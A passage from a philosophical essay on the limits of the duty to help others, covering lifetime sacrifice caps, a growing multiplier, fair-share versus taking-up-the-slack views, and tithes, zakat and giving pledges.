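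Cullity reaches the aggregative approach by a different route. He argues that if we must help others to get goods such as friendship, it can't be wrong to have them ourselves. Brand-Ballard adds an example to the case against this argument. You drop a bag of diamonds in a river, a few of them yours and the rest stolen, and a passer-by can retrieve only the whole bag. Perhaps the passer-by should leave it there, but your interest in your own diamonds is still a reason to help, even if a stronger reason outweighs it. Similarly, friendship can give us a reason to help people who should still put famine relief first. If so, the case for counting past sacrifices has to rest on our claim to a life with some room for our own projects and interests.

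Cullity asks what overall policy of personal spending a person could reasonably have, and allows one that leaves room for friendships and projects. He also considers a "nightmare scenario" in which he meets practically unlimited numbers of people who need rescuing everywhere he goes. He finds it more plausible that he would be allowed to spend his mornings saving lives and his afternoons on his own life than that he would have to keep going without ever stopping. In *Requirement* (2004), a later chapter of the book, he says that some personal spending remains indefensible, and that the resulting view is demanding but not puritanical.

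Koltonski thinks people have a claim to live their own lives, but he doubts that it limits the duty to aid, which may still be as demanding as Singer says. When it is, he thinks the affluent person's complaint should be against the institutions that leave so many others in desperate need. They wrong her too, by leaving her with a duty that takes over her life. Lisa certainly has a complaint against the hackers, and it is a fair point that being wronged doesn't cancel her duty to the children. But having somebody to blame doesn't help her decide when to go into the bank. And if an earthquake had put the children in danger, there might be nobody to blame, though she would have lost just as much of her life.

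### A ceiling on lifetime sacrifice

The simplest aggregative rule caps what anyone can be required to sacrifice over a lifetime. Noggle finds versions of it in Cullity, in Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism and in Liam Murphy's view that you need only do what would be your share if everybody did theirs. The three disagree about how to set the cap. If it is 10 units, Olivia has to meet the first ten of her hundred requests, and after that nobody can require any more of her.

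The rule is hard to defend when the next request is very easy to meet. Noggle's example is Alice, who has reached her maximum when she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving the child would muddy her clothes, and under the rule she may walk past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection with a rescue that costs $1. Hooker grants that it can sound mean to say you have done your part, and asks how it could ever be permissible to "shut the gates of mercy on mankind". He accepts the limit because he can't see another way to stop morality from being outrageously demanding.

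Cullity tries to avoid this result by having the rescuer take the price of the ruined trousers off next month's donation to Oxfam. Noggle replies that this works only for people who are still giving in instalments. Someone who gave a whole inheritance to UNICEF at once, or worked for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years, may have no donation next month to reduce. Cullity also denies that people have a "moral account" they can add to until they have done enough. But Noggle points out that if there is a maximum sacrifice that can be required and past sacrifices count towards it, a person can reach it. He imagines a firefighter who rescues children from a burning school bus and whose injuries permanently deprive her of several of the things that make a life go well. She has already lost more than Cullity thinks beneficence can require. Most people would agree that she has done enough, but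 would still expect her to throw a nearby rope to a drowning child.

### A multiplier that grows with past sacrifice

It is possible to give Alice some relief without letting her ignore the child. The multiplier can grow as she gives up more, so that a further sacrifice has to do more good before she is required to make it. As an illustration, let S be the total she has sacrificed so far in helping others, and let

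M = 10 + S/5

Suppose a person must help whenever the benefit to others is more than M times the cost to her, and M rises with S, the total she has already sacrificed. When S is 0, M is 10, so she must meet a request that costs her 1 unit and brings others 12. After ten such requests, S is 10 and M is 12. The benefit of an eleventh would no longer be more than M times its cost, so she may refuse it. But if the eleventh request is a rescue that brings others 1,000 units for each unit it costs her, she must still help.

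| Good to others per unit of cost | She must help until S reaches |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 4,950 |

This matches what most people would say about Alice. As her sacrifices add up, she can first turn down moderately useful requests, and only much later, if ever, the urgent and easy ones.

The formula needs an adjustment for large requests. If someone asks her for 100 units at once to bring others 1,200, S is still 0 when she decides, so M is 10 and she has to agree. If they asked for one unit at a time, she could stop after ten. To avoid rewarding people for asking for everything at once, M has to rise within a request as well as between requests. If each unit has its own multiplier, the average over the 100 units is about 20. She may then refuse, because the benefit of 1,200 is less than the required 2,000.

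The right answer is less clear at the far end of the table. At 4,950 units even the easiest rescue becomes optional, which brings back the objection to a ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia holds that however much you have sacrificed, you must still save a life if all you stand to lose is clean clothes. We could add this rule by capping M at, say, 500, but then a person who met one 1,000-to-1 rescue after another would have to go on for ever. The encyclopedia also says that nobody has to keep saving children from hundreds of ponds. The two claims are compatible only if the later rescues require a greater sacrifice than the early ones. They may do for Lisa, who by then has no evenings left and is giving up her last chance of doing anything else. But someone who could make each rescue by flicking a switch as she walked past would give up no more for the later ones, so perhaps she does have to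 make them all.

We also have to decide what counts towards S. The firefighter's injuries should count, since she got them by helping. If she had got the same injuries falling off a ladder at home, she would have sacrificed nothing for others, but it would seem harsh to ask more of her because of that. One solution is to count only sacrifices made for others in S, and to account for bad luck separately by recognising that the next $200 is a greater loss to someone who has less.

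The argument also gives no reason to divide by 5 rather than some other number. If Olivia divided by 50, she would have to meet a hundred requests instead of ten before she could stop. The rule has the right form, but it leaves her no clearer about where to stop than a fixed multiplier did.

### Pummer on frequent rescues

Theron Pummer defends a rule of this kind in "Frequent Rescues", the sixth chapter of *The Rules of Rescue*, where he says that sacrifices over a lifetime amplify permitting reasons. On this view, Olivia's past sacrifices strengthen the reason to refuse that today's sacrifice already gives her, but they don't give her a separate reason. If helping requires no sacrifice today, her past sacrifices have nothing to strengthen, and she has to help however much she has done. The formula gives the same result, because any multiplier times zero is zero.

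In *When can you refuse to rescue?*, a short summary of the chapter for Oxford University Press, Pummer returns to his case of the stranger drowning thousands of miles away, whom you can save by pressing a button. Now another stranger needs saving every hour, and each press takes a little more of your money or time. Pummer thinks you have to press the button often enough to make a significant sacrifice, but not every time, because the total over a lifetime would be enormous. He admits that he can't say exactly where the limit falls. He thinks a decade is too much to give up for a life but an hour isn't, and that people with plenty of money and well-being have to do more than people with little.

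Pummer thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to how much people have to help, and too little to when. Suppose you have to spend 10% of your lifetime's money and time on helping distant strangers. It would be absurd if you had to start adult life by rescuing people, stopping only to eat and sleep, until you reached 10%. A better reading lets you refuse on any occasion as long as you could still reach 10% later. But that may be too lenient, because 10% of a 40-year working life is four years, so you could refuse every request for the first 36 years and still comply. Pummer notes that people are often unsure whether they will help enough later if they don't start now, and he thinks a decent person in that position would start.

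He argues that you may refuse to make a sacrifice now if you reasonably expect that, over your whole life, you will have sacrificed enough in helping others. Future sacrifices can therefore count as well as past ones. This helps someone like a medical student who has given very little so far but will spend her career treating poor patients. It is also open to abuse, because anyone can refuse to help now on the grounds that they plan to be generous later in life.

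The word "reasonably" matters because people don't always carry out their intentions. Suppose Olivia has given up nothing so far but intends to give up 10 units before she retires. If those 10 units count in full, M is 12 and she may refuse a request that would bring 12 units for 1. If she is only 70% likely to carry out her intention, it seems fairer to count 7 units, which lowers M to 11.4, so she has to help. Each year she delays also gives her more evidence that she will delay again, so she can't use the same excuse forever. If she sincerely and reasonably expected to give but died unexpectedly at 40, she would have given too little without having acted badly on any particular day. Pummer is most confident that a person who meets his condition acts as a decent person would, whatever else we say about her.

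He is less sure about people who make all their sacrifices early. He imagines a saint who in her twenties sacrifices far more than anyone could be required to in a lifetime, and asks whether she could spend the rest of her life relaxing and drinking margaritas, which he says may seem implausible. With S at 200, the formula gives her an M of 50, so she still has to make the easiest rescues but can ignore nearly everything else.

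Noggle's own proposal may explain why this seems wrong. He treats beneficence as an imperfect duty to make other people's welfare one of the central concerns of your life. He compares this to Jane's project of restoring an old bungalow. She needn't work on it at every opportunity, and after an exhausting stretch she might leave it alone for a long time and still care about it. But if she has the time and money and never touches it again, we would conclude that she has given up on it. Similarly, the saint has earned a long rest, but if she never again takes an interest in anybody's troubles, other people's welfare is no longer a concern of hers. I would add that she might keep the concern while sacrificing very little, and Noggle doesn't specify exactly how little is too little. His view is better at explaining why nobody is ever completely finished with helping than at measuring how much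 they owe.

Pummer's other difficulty is about rescues close at hand. Someone might tell a drowning stranger, "I already give so much to charity that I won't make the small extra sacrifice of saving you." Most people think this is worse than telling a charity the same thing, and Pummer asks whether they have a good reason for thinking so. A growing multiplier supports their view only if the nearby rescue costs less. In two cases from his book, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, saving a life through a malaria charity costs $3,000 and saving a stranger in a pond costs $6,000. The charity does twice as much good for the money, so a generous person who went by the multiplier would be free to refuse the stranger before they were free to refuse the charity. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a separate duty of rescue, which past donations can't weaken in the same way. Pummer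 himself denies that distance makes a difference.

Another complaint in the review is that he doesn't say how strong permitting reasons are. He compares them to a breakwater that can be built high enough to hold back a tide of requiring reasons. As the reviewer says, the image is of limited use until we know how high a breakwater has to be, and it isn't obvious that the answer will be moderate.

Pummer concludes that people who aren't required to be effective altruists may still have to help as much as if they were. Olivia might be free to take no interest in comparing charities, and to care more about quilts than about global health. But if she may keep today's $200 only because of what she will give over her life, she has to give that lifetime amount. It could be as much as someone would give whose main project is doing good. So even if she may say no on a particular Saturday, she could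 still owe a lot over her life.

### Having done too little

If sacrificing a lot can strengthen your permission to refuse further sacrifices, sacrificing too little might weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes somebody who has wrongly refused many chances to benefit others by well over ten times what she would sacrifice. Now she can benefit somebody by nine times what she would sacrifice. Perhaps she must do so, even though another person would be permitted to refuse. The encyclopedia suggests that people who take up charity work when they retire, because they want to "give back", may be responding to this.

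The formula can include such cases if S falls below zero when someone fails to make a required sacrifice. A shortfall of 10 units lowers M to 8, and then she has to help, because 9 is more than 8. A student whose help nobody has yet needed would still have an S of 0. The student and the retired person have sacrificed equally little, but only the retired person has refused to help when she had to.

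Some people will ask why this stranger should benefit from her having been stingy with others, since she can't make it up to the people she failed and he wasn't one of them. This objection has the same form as the thousand-and-first person's complaint and can be answered the same way. His need is no greater because of her past, but she has less of an excuse for ignoring it, having already kept more for herself than she was entitled to. Anyone who rejects this reply will find it hard to explain why past generosity should make any difference.

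Another explanation doesn't treat her past as a debt. At 25 she could reasonably expect to help later, but at 65 she has fewer years left to do so, and she can less often refuse on the grounds that she will do enough in the end. This applies equally to people who did nothing wrong, such as someone who was too poor to give until she inherited money at 60.

Any such increase has to stop somewhere. According to the encyclopedia, even someone who has been extremely selfish should not have to give up their own life to save two other people. If all three lives are worth the same, M can never fall below 2. The formula reaches that point at a shortfall of 40 units, so a person who has refused more than 40 would owe no more on the next occasion than someone who has refused exactly 40.

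## Doing your share when others do not do theirs

Suppose the flood leaves several families homeless, and $1,000 would house them for a week. Olivia is one of 100 equally well-off people who could pay, so each of them owes $10. She pays, but 50 of the others give nothing, which leaves the families $500 short. Another $10 would hardly affect her, and she hasn't given up enough in the past to refuse on those grounds. But it bothers her that other people owed the missing money.

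### Murphy's fair-share view

Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that beneficence is a collective duty. The 100 people together have a duty to house the families, and Olivia's own duty is only her fair part of it. Under Murphy's compliance condition, a principle of beneficence must not demand more of you when others fail to comply than it would if everyone complied. Noggle quotes him as writing, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." On this view, Olivia still owes $10. If the people willing to pay had to fill the gap, they would split the whole $1,000 among themselves, and she would owe $20.

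| People who give nothing | Each of the rest owes, on the fair-share view | Amount this raises | Each of the rest owes, if they must fill the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $500 | $20 |
| 90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| 99 | $10 | $10 | $1,000 |

Few people would accept every entry in the last column. But someone who thinks Olivia must make up the shortfall can add a prerogative that lets her stop when the cost to her becomes too great. The more interesting disagreement is about the second row, where she can easily afford the $20.

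Singer considered the same complaint in his 1972 essay, as *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) recounts. If every affluent person gave £5 to famine relief, nobody would have to give more. Singer replied that most people were not giving £5, so he would prevent more suffering by giving more than that himself.

Murphy's main aim is not to protect people from heavy demands but to object that utilitarianism is unfair to those who comply with it. He thinks the complaint that it demands too much is little more than a defence of the status quo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how different these two complaints are. Suppose two people are drowning and only you can save them, but doing so would kill you. Murphy's view gives you no exemption, because nobody else has failed to do anything, though it exempts Olivia from paying a second $10.

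Murphy says the second $10 isn't unfair in the standard sense, because a rule that tells everyone to do as much good as they can makes the same demand of each person, including the 50 who gave nothing. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, thinks this concedes too much. He imagines a prisoner who agrees to do a month's extra work for extra rations. After the month, the warden demands a second month of work before he will hand over the rations. The warden can't defend himself by saying that he treats every prisoner this way. Horton argues that fairness also requires the burden of a common task to fall on everyone who ought to contribute, not only on those who do. He seems right, so Olivia has a real complaint, but we still need to know whom it is against and whether it entitles her to keep the money.

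### How big is a share?

Olivia's share was easy to work out because the example specified the cost, the group and what everyone could afford. People can dispute all three. If the families need two weeks in a hostel rather than one, she owes $20. If 100 people in the next town could also help, she owes $5. If half of the original 100 have twice as much money as the others, and shares are proportional to means, the richer half owe $13.33 each and the poorer half $6.67. Fair shares also depend on ability. Finley describes three drowning children and two swimmers, one of whom could save two children as easily as the other could save one. In a fair division, the better swimmer saves two.

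On Murphy's view, the reason for the shortfall also matters. If the 50 people who gave nothing had lost their savings in the flood, they would never have had a share, and the other 50 would have owed $20 each. So Olivia owes $10 if her neighbours chose not to give and $20 if they couldn't afford to. The families' need is the same in both cases, and Olivia may not know which case she is in, since people who don't reply to an appeal seldom explain why.

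It is also unclear when to calculate the shares. In Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory*, which surveys this debate, ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are on the shore, so each adult's share is one child. If five adults leave, we could recalculate the shares, giving each of the remaining five a duty to save two. Murphy has to reject this, because it would bring back the growing demands he objects to. He has to calculate the shares at one moment and keep them fixed. But if one adult reaches the pond at 10.05, another twenty seconds later and so on, any choice of moment seems arbitrary.

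Even then, shares can't stay fixed whatever happens. Suppose one of the ten adults saves all ten children with no noticeable effort. The other nine can hardly still have a duty to save a child each when no children are left in the pond. Kugelberg and Stemplowska conclude that a person's duty already depends on what remains to be done after others have acted, not only on her initial share. Murphy could accept this and say that shares may shrink but never grow, since nobody has reason to complain about being let off. That position is consistent, but the limit on growth then has to come from fairness. The collective nature of the duty doesn't explain it, because ten people can have a collective duty whether or not they recalculate their shares when some leave.

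### The second child

The most common objection uses a case in which Jane and John come upon two drowning children, and each could save either child at a small cost. John walks away. Jane pulls out one child, which was her share, and the second is still in the water. If she never has to do more than her share, she may leave the second child to drown. Horton and Finley take Murphy to accept this. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read him as allowing that his principle may not apply in some special emergencies, though it would apply if such emergencies kept recurring.

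In Richard Arneson's version, which Noggle retells, a hundred people are drowning and a hundred bystanders are next to a hundred life preservers. Ninety-nine can't be bothered to throw one. The remaining bystander, Mel, throws one, and on the fair-share view she has then done all she has to do, even though throwing another would take a few seconds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a case in which doing your share achieves nothing. You and another person could save a third person's life for a total of $20, but the other person refuses to pay his $10, and your $10 alone would save nobody. On the fair-share view, you have no duty to pay the full $20. If the other person had no money, the whole $20 would be your share, because only you could help. The third person's life would therefore depend on whether the other person was unable or just unwilling to pay.

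The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), from Philosophy, et cetera, argues that fairness is a reason to do more than your share when others do not do theirs. We should not have to suffer for other people's moral failings, but neither should the people who need help, and they would suffer far more. When John walks away from a drowning child, either Jane gets wet a second time or the child drowns. If it is unfair to make Jane suffer for John's selfishness, it is much more unfair to make the child suffer for it.

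Horton thinks the fair-share view can survive these cases if its defenders weigh unfairness against other considerations instead of treating it as an absolute limit. The objection to doing more than your share is weak when the extra cost is small and grows stronger as the cost rises. As an invented example, suppose Jane's multiplier is normally 10, costs beyond her fair share count one and a half times as much, and a child's life is worth 1,000 units. If saving the second child would cost Jane 1 unit, the unfairness raises the benefit needed from 10 units to 15, and she must still save the child. If it would cost her 80 units, the benefit needed rises from 800 to 1,200, and she may refuse.

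This version gives sensible answers in the easy cases, but its answer in the hard case is still troubling. If a fallen tree had kept John from the pond, Jane would have had to sacrifice 80 to save the second child, because nobody would have treated her unfairly. The child is in the same danger either way, and it is hard to see why John's callousness should weaken the child's claim to Jane's help.

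### Justice, humanity and rescue

David Miller defends fair shares on different grounds. In the summary of his chapter *Taking up the slack?* (2013), he asks what justice requires of people who have done their part when others have shirked theirs. His examples include rescues, world poverty, quotas for ocean fishing and agreements to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that Miller objects to treating shirkers like fallen trees. On his view, John is a moral agent, so responsibility for the second child stays with him and doesn't pass to Jane.

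Miller thinks Jane may still have a duty to help the second child. Owen (2018), in *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, explains Miller's position as a distinction between two kinds of duty. Justice requires people to do their fair share, and others may legitimately force them to do it. Beyond that share, people may have humanitarian duties to help if the burden is reasonable, but nobody may force them to fulfil these. If Jane leaves the second child, the child has a main complaint against John and a secondary one against Jane.

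This avoids the worst result of Murphy's view, but it gives people like Olivia much less relief than it seems to. She wants to know whether she may keep the second $10, and keeping it would be wrong if she has a humanitarian duty to give it. Miller's distinction is more useful to a government deciding whom to tax or a court deciding whom to punish. The distinction is also debatable in the pond case, because many people would think a police officer who couldn't swim was justified in ordering Jane to go back for the second child.

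Miller's premise about responsibility is also weaker than it looks. A robber who leaves a traveller injured is fully responsible for the traveller's condition, but a passer-by still has to call an ambulance. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out, people don't generally think that a wrongdoer's responsibility excuses everyone else from helping the victim. Likewise, John can remain responsible for the second child while Jane acquires a duty to save her.

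A defender of Murphy might instead appeal to a separate, stricter duty of rescue. People would then owe only their fair share of charitable giving, but anyone who can easily pull a child from a pond would have to do so whatever others do. This would explain why Jane and Mel have to keep going and still let Olivia stop at $10. But the $20 life is harder to classify. It looks like a rescue if you are standing next to the dying person, and like charity if you and your partner are paying for medicine overseas. The unfairness between the two of you is the same in both cases. If it matters so little beside the pond, it would be surprising for it to be decisive whenever the person is far away.

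*The limits of nonideal duties* partly defends Murphy, arguing that three common objections to his account fail. It also suggests that fair shares might give people duties at least as extensive as a duty to fill the gap would. This could happen, for example, if the common task is very large. Murphy takes a person's share to be what she would have to do if everybody did as much good as they could, which for someone in Olivia's position might be far more than $10 for one flood. But a large share doesn't help the second child if Jane has already done her share.

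### Taking up the slack

The opposing view is that people who have done their share must often take up the slack, that is, do some of what others have left undone. Zofia Stemplowska, Anja Karnein, Michael Ridge and Arneson all criticise the idea that a person's duty stops at her share, though not all for the same reasons. The basic argument is that the second child needs help just as much as the first and Jane can provide it just as easily, so whatever made it her duty to save the first child still applies.

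Taking up the slack makes sense only when it would do some good. If it takes all ten adults to pull one child out of the pond, and nine leave, the tenth has no duty to stand in the water alone. Other people's failures can therefore reduce a person's duty as well as increase it. A country that cuts its fishing below its quota might achieve nothing if other fleets catch the fish it leaves. Miller's fishing and emissions examples differ in this way from the pond, where nobody can undo what Jane does.

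Owen gives an example of how the willing should divide the extra work. Five countries with identical capacities have to protect refugees from a sixth, and the total burden is 30 units, so each country's fair share is 6. Country A, which borders the sixth, carries 12 units. B, C and D carry 4 each and refuse to take more, and E carries 6. Owen thinks that if nobody can make B, C and D comply, E should take 3 units from A, so that A and E carry 9 each. Matthias Hoesch thinks E may refuse because it has done its share. He points out that the transfer would reduce the inequality between A and E but increase it between E and B, C and D. Owen replies that 9, 9, 4, 4, 4 is still a more equal distribution than 12, 6, 4, 4, 4, and that each extra unit usually strains a country's services more than the last.

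A is already protecting the refugees, so E's help would benefit A more than the refugees. This makes the example a weaker case for a strict duty than the example of the second child, but it shows that a person who stops at her share may leave the rest to someone more generous. If 49 people each paid $20 for the hostel and Olivia paid $10, she would have paid her share under full compliance while relying on the others to pay more than theirs.

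Owen also holds that effective protection must come before fairness between the countries. The countries jointly owe the refugees protection and are jointly responsible for making one another comply. If each may stop at its share, the refugees suffer for the group's failure to enforce its own rules. This argument applies less directly to Olivia, who has no authority over her neighbours and never had the chance to set up a scheme that would make them do their share.

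Finley describes and rejects a compromise from Ridge, who thinks the rescuers and the people who need rescuing should share the burdens that shirkers leave. Suppose the families include 50 people, and the missing $500 is divided equally between them and the 50 contributors. Each contributor pays another $5, making $15, and each of the 50 people goes without $5 worth of accommodation. Finley objects that this treats people who are owed help as though they owed some of it themselves. The objection seems right if going without means sleeping outside, but Ridge's proposal is more attractive if it means a hostel with thinner mattresses.

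Another worry, raised by L. Jonathan Cohen in 1981, is that if everyone knows the conscientious will make up any shortfall, people tempted to give nothing will find it easier to do so. Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, compares taking up the slack to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If John knows that Jane will rescue any child he leaves, he can avoid the effort by leaving first. Jane has the same incentive, and if they both leave, both children drown.

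Finley replies that "expecting" others to help can mean predicting that they will or thinking that they morally ought to. John can predict that Jane will save both children, but at the outset he can morally expect her to save only one. His own share is still one child, so he does wrong by leaving even if both survive. This answers the idea that a duty to take up the slack would excuse John, but Finley accepts that it doesn't show he would be any less tempted to leave. That temptation is a good reason for charities to publish who has paid, or for governments to use taxes instead of appeals, but not for Jane to let a child drown once John has gone.

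### Who has to repay the people who do more

If it is unfair that Jane has to save the second child, somebody is treating her unfairly. Murphy finds the fault in the moral principle that requires the rescue. Finley finds it in John, who wrongs the child by not saving her and wrongs Jane by leaving his share of the rescue to her. Following Karnein, Finley thinks this unfairness affects what John owes Jane afterwards but doesn't weaken Jane's duty to the child.

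This seems a better account than Horton's. Jane's complaint is about how the burden is divided between her and John, so it makes sense for him to answer it. If Jane could answer it by leaving the child, the child would suffer despite being the only one at the pond with no part in the unfairness.

In the hostel example, if the 50 contributors each pay $20, the families get everything they need, and each of the 50 shirkers owes the contributors $10. A shirker who later regrets giving nothing should divide that $10 among them, at 20 cents each. If the contributors stop at $15, they have paid $250 more than their shares and the families are still $250 short. The shirkers' $500 would exactly cover both amounts, but if only some of them paid, it seems right to house the families before repaying Olivia, since their need is more urgent.

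Shirkers sometimes say that their contribution would have made no difference. Finley imagines six drowning children and three equally good swimmers, each of whom can save two children easily and three at most. One saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. Jones points out that her failure to help added nothing to the first swimmer's burden, because if she had helped and Smith hadn't, she and the first swimmer would have saved three each. Smith can make the same argument.

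Finley answers with a case in which two people each hold one ingredient of an antidote. If one refuses to give his up while the other does all she can, only he is responsible for the patient's death. If neither is willing, both are responsible, even though neither could have saved the patient alone. Smith and Jones are like the two who refuse. This seems right about blame, but how to divide the compensation is less clear. The first swimmer saved only one extra child, so perhaps Smith and Jones each owe half the compensation for that rescue.

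People don't owe anything for a shortfall that wasn't their fault. Finley holds people responsible only if they could recognise what they ought to do, could bring themselves to do it, and were not under serious outside pressure. Olivia's neighbour also isn't a shirker just because he gave nothing to the hostel. Finley's example is Italy, which began a search and rescue programme after a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, and later appealed to the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Italy could have complained if France had been doing nothing for refugees anywhere. But Finley thinks France could meet that complaint by doing its share on Bulgaria's land border, even though this would not lighten Italy's burden. Similarly, a neighbour who spends every weekend at a hospice may be doing his share of helping people, and Olivia would need to know a lot about his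 life before she could demand $10 from him.

In practice, shirkers hardly ever repay anyone, so Olivia's right to compensation may not be worth much to her. But the families have no more chance than she does of making the shirkers pay, and they have much more to lose.

### Whether the extra is supererogatory

On Murphy's view, Olivia's second $10 is supererogatory. If she has a duty to take up the slack, she owes the second $10, and she goes beyond duty only when the extra cost is large enough that she may refuse. Whether the gift is supererogatory could therefore differ between the two views, even though its benefit and its cost to her are the same. On Miller's view, it could be a humanitarian duty, and so not supererogatory, although nobody could force her to give it.

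The case for a duty to do more than your share is strongest when people face death or homelessness and helping them takes little extra sacrifice. It is much weaker when less is at stake. Suppose 20 singers should each stack five chairs after a concert, but half of them go to the pub instead. Olivia stacks her five. If the hall's caretaker can easily finish the job in the morning, stacking more would be kind, but it is hard to believe that going home would be wrong. Her duty ends with her share here because nobody needs the other chairs stacked badly enough to make that her job too.

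When the need is serious, having given her share means she has a complaint against those who did nothing, but she has no right to stop. If past sacrifices count toward her limit, however, the second $10 counts as well as the first, so she might reasonably reach that limit sooner than if everyone had paid.

Even when the extra is optional, other people's failure to pay their share doesn't make it less valuable, and can make it more so. If all 100 people had paid, the families would have had their beds, and another $10 from Olivia might have bought them some magazines. With half the money missing, her $10 helps to pay for a bed.

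## Fixed shares of income and how they affect giving

The hostel appeal gave Olivia an exact figure, but no theory covered so far determines whether she should give 2% of her income or 40%. Several religious traditions and some modern campaigners do specify a share. To compare their figures, suppose Olivia's household earns $120,000 a year and has $80,000 in savings and investments, not counting its home. The calculations leave out tax for simplicity.

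### Tithes, zakat and the Jewish fifth

"Tithe" is an old word for a tenth. In the Hebrew Bible, farmers owed a tenth of their produce to the Levites, who served at the sanctuary and had no land of their own, and in some years a tithe also went to the poor. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints still teaches that giving a tenth of income is a duty, and members must declare that they pay it before they may enter a temple. Many other Christians treat a tenth as a guideline, partly because Paul told the Corinthians to give what they had decided to give, and not under compulsion. On either view, the household's tithe is $12,000. Most of that usually supports a church, so paying it doesn't settle what Olivia owes to people in need. The Latter-day Saints ask for separate offerings for the poor.

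Zakat, one of the five pillars of Islam, is a duty. Muslims whose savings, gold and business stock stay above a threshold for a lunar year owe 2.5% of the whole amount. Many authorities set the threshold at the value of 85 grams of gold. Olivia's household would owe $2,000. A family with the same salary and $1 million in investments would owe $25,000, and a family that spent everything it earned would owe nothing. The rate for crops is a tenth if they are watered by rain and a twentieth if they have to be irrigated, so it is lower for crops that cost more to grow. Anything a Muslim gives beyond zakat is voluntary and praiseworthy. This makes zakat the clearest case of a tradition separating duty from supererogation at a stated figure.

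Maimonides, writing in the twelfth century, called giving a fifth the best way to fulfil the Jewish commandment to give charity, a tenth middling, and anything less stingy. According to the Talmud, rabbis at Usha in Galilee had ruled in the second century that nobody should give away more than a fifth, in case he came to need other people's help himself. Under these rules, Olivia's household would give between $12,000 and $24,000.

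The limit is meant to keep donors from becoming dependent on others, and this reason also determines the exceptions. A dying person can't become dependent, and the Talmud tells of Mar Ukva, who gave away half his wealth on his deathbed. Some later authorities also let the very rich give more than a fifth, or lift the limit when lives are at stake. Fritts and Miller imagined a strict rule that made it wrong to give more than 20%, and it was hard to see why any society would want one. The Jewish rule suggests a reason, since an over-generous donor may become another poor person for the community to support. A consequentialist could accept this reason, unlike Scheffler's argument for a prerogative. But it doesn't justify a limit for someone who could give away half her income and still live comfortably.

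### Singer's scale and the 10% pledge

Singer's *The Life You Can Save* proposed a scale in which the share given rises with income. In the 2009 edition, Americans earning between about $105,000 and $148,000 would give 5%. People earning more would give 5% of the first $148,000, 10% of the next $235,000 and higher shares of each band above that, up to a third of anything over $10.7 million. Olivia's household would give $6,000. A household earning $400,000 would give $33,450, or a little over 8%.

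Singer thinks duty goes beyond these amounts. He proposed them as a public standard because he expected that asking people to give much more than their neighbours did would put them off, so less money would reach the poor. Olivia could therefore give the full amount on the scale and, by Singer's strong principle, still be wrong to keep most of the other $114,000.

The campaign group Giving What We Can asks for more than Singer's scale sets at her income. People who take its pledge, set out in *The 10% Pledge*, promise to give at least a tenth of their income until they retire to whichever organisations they believe can use it most effectively to improve others' lives. By August 2026, 11,153 people from 118 countries had taken it. Another 1,603 were on a Trial Pledge, for which they chose their own percentage and a period of between six months and five years. The group's *A powerful community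 of effective givers* puts donations through the two pledges at $370 million. About 1,100 people took the 10% pledge in the year before the group's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), which set a target of roughly 1,500 more.

Only 22 people had taken the group's Further Pledge, in which they choose an allowance to live on and give away everything above it. If Olivia's household chose $70,000, it would give $50,000, and any pay rise would go entirely to charity.

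| Standard | The household gives | What the figure marks | What it implies about the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tithe, Latter-day Saints | $12,000 | A duty | The poor have a further claim on it |
| Tithe, many other Christians | $12,000 | A guideline | Each giver decides |
| Zakat | $2,000 | A duty | Giving more is voluntary and good |
| Jewish tenth | $12,000 | The ordinary standard | Giving up to a fifth is better |
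| Jewish fifth | $24,000 | An ideal and a cap | Keep it, with some exceptions |
| Singer's scale | $6,000 | A public target | Keeping it may still be wrong |
| 10% Pledge | $12,000 | A voluntary minimum, then a promise | Each giver decides |
| Further Pledge, $70,000 allowance | $50,000 | A cap on what the giver keeps | The allowance is hers to spend |

The amounts range from $2,000 to $50,000, partly because the figures have different purposes. Zakat and Singer's scale both come to less than a tenth of income here, but a Muslim who has paid $2,000 has fulfilled the duty of zakat, while Singer thinks someone who has given $6,000 probably still has a duty to give more. Four of the rows list $12,000, but the views they describe differ on whether giving less would be wrong.

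### Berg on why it should be a tenth

Berg (2023), in *Why Ten Percent?*, observes that effective altruists are much stricter about where people give than about how much. They will criticise a donor who pays to train guide dogs when the same money could prevent blindness in poor countries. Yet they count someone who gives a tenth of their income as a full member of the movement, although giving two tenths would do far more good. Berg considers six explanations for this asymmetry and finds none that fully justifies it.

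Perhaps there is a best charity to give to but no natural limit on how much to give. William MacAskill, one of the founders of Giving What We Can, has called 10% "a totally arbitrary number", though he likes that it is round, achievable and more than people would give anyway. Berg replies that the contrast between where to give and how much isn't so sharp. When she wrote, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, listed four top charities rather than one. Many effective altruists are also utilitarians, who do have a natural stopping point, much like the one in Singer's strong principle, which for most of them is well above a tenth of income.

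MacAskill also describes effective altruism as a project that people may take up, not a set of claims about duty. Surveys of the movement give this mixed support, since over 56% of members who answered in 2017 thought of it more as a duty or obligation than as an opportunity. Berg's better objection is that effective altruists don't behave as if it were optional. Singer criticised the entertainment magnate David Geffen for giving millions to Lincoln Center, a performing arts centre in New York, and it makes little sense to criticise someone for not sharing your project. Calling effective altruism a project also doesn't explain why its members should give a particular share of income. People can take up pottery as a career or do it twice a year, and they could likewise take up effective giving at 1% or 75%.

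This last point seems hasty. A running club can expect its members to turn up once a week without believing that everybody ought to run, or that once a week is anything more than a convenient rule. The pledge could work the same way. But effective altruists would then have to stop telling people who don't give that they are doing something wrong, and Berg is right that they would find that hard.

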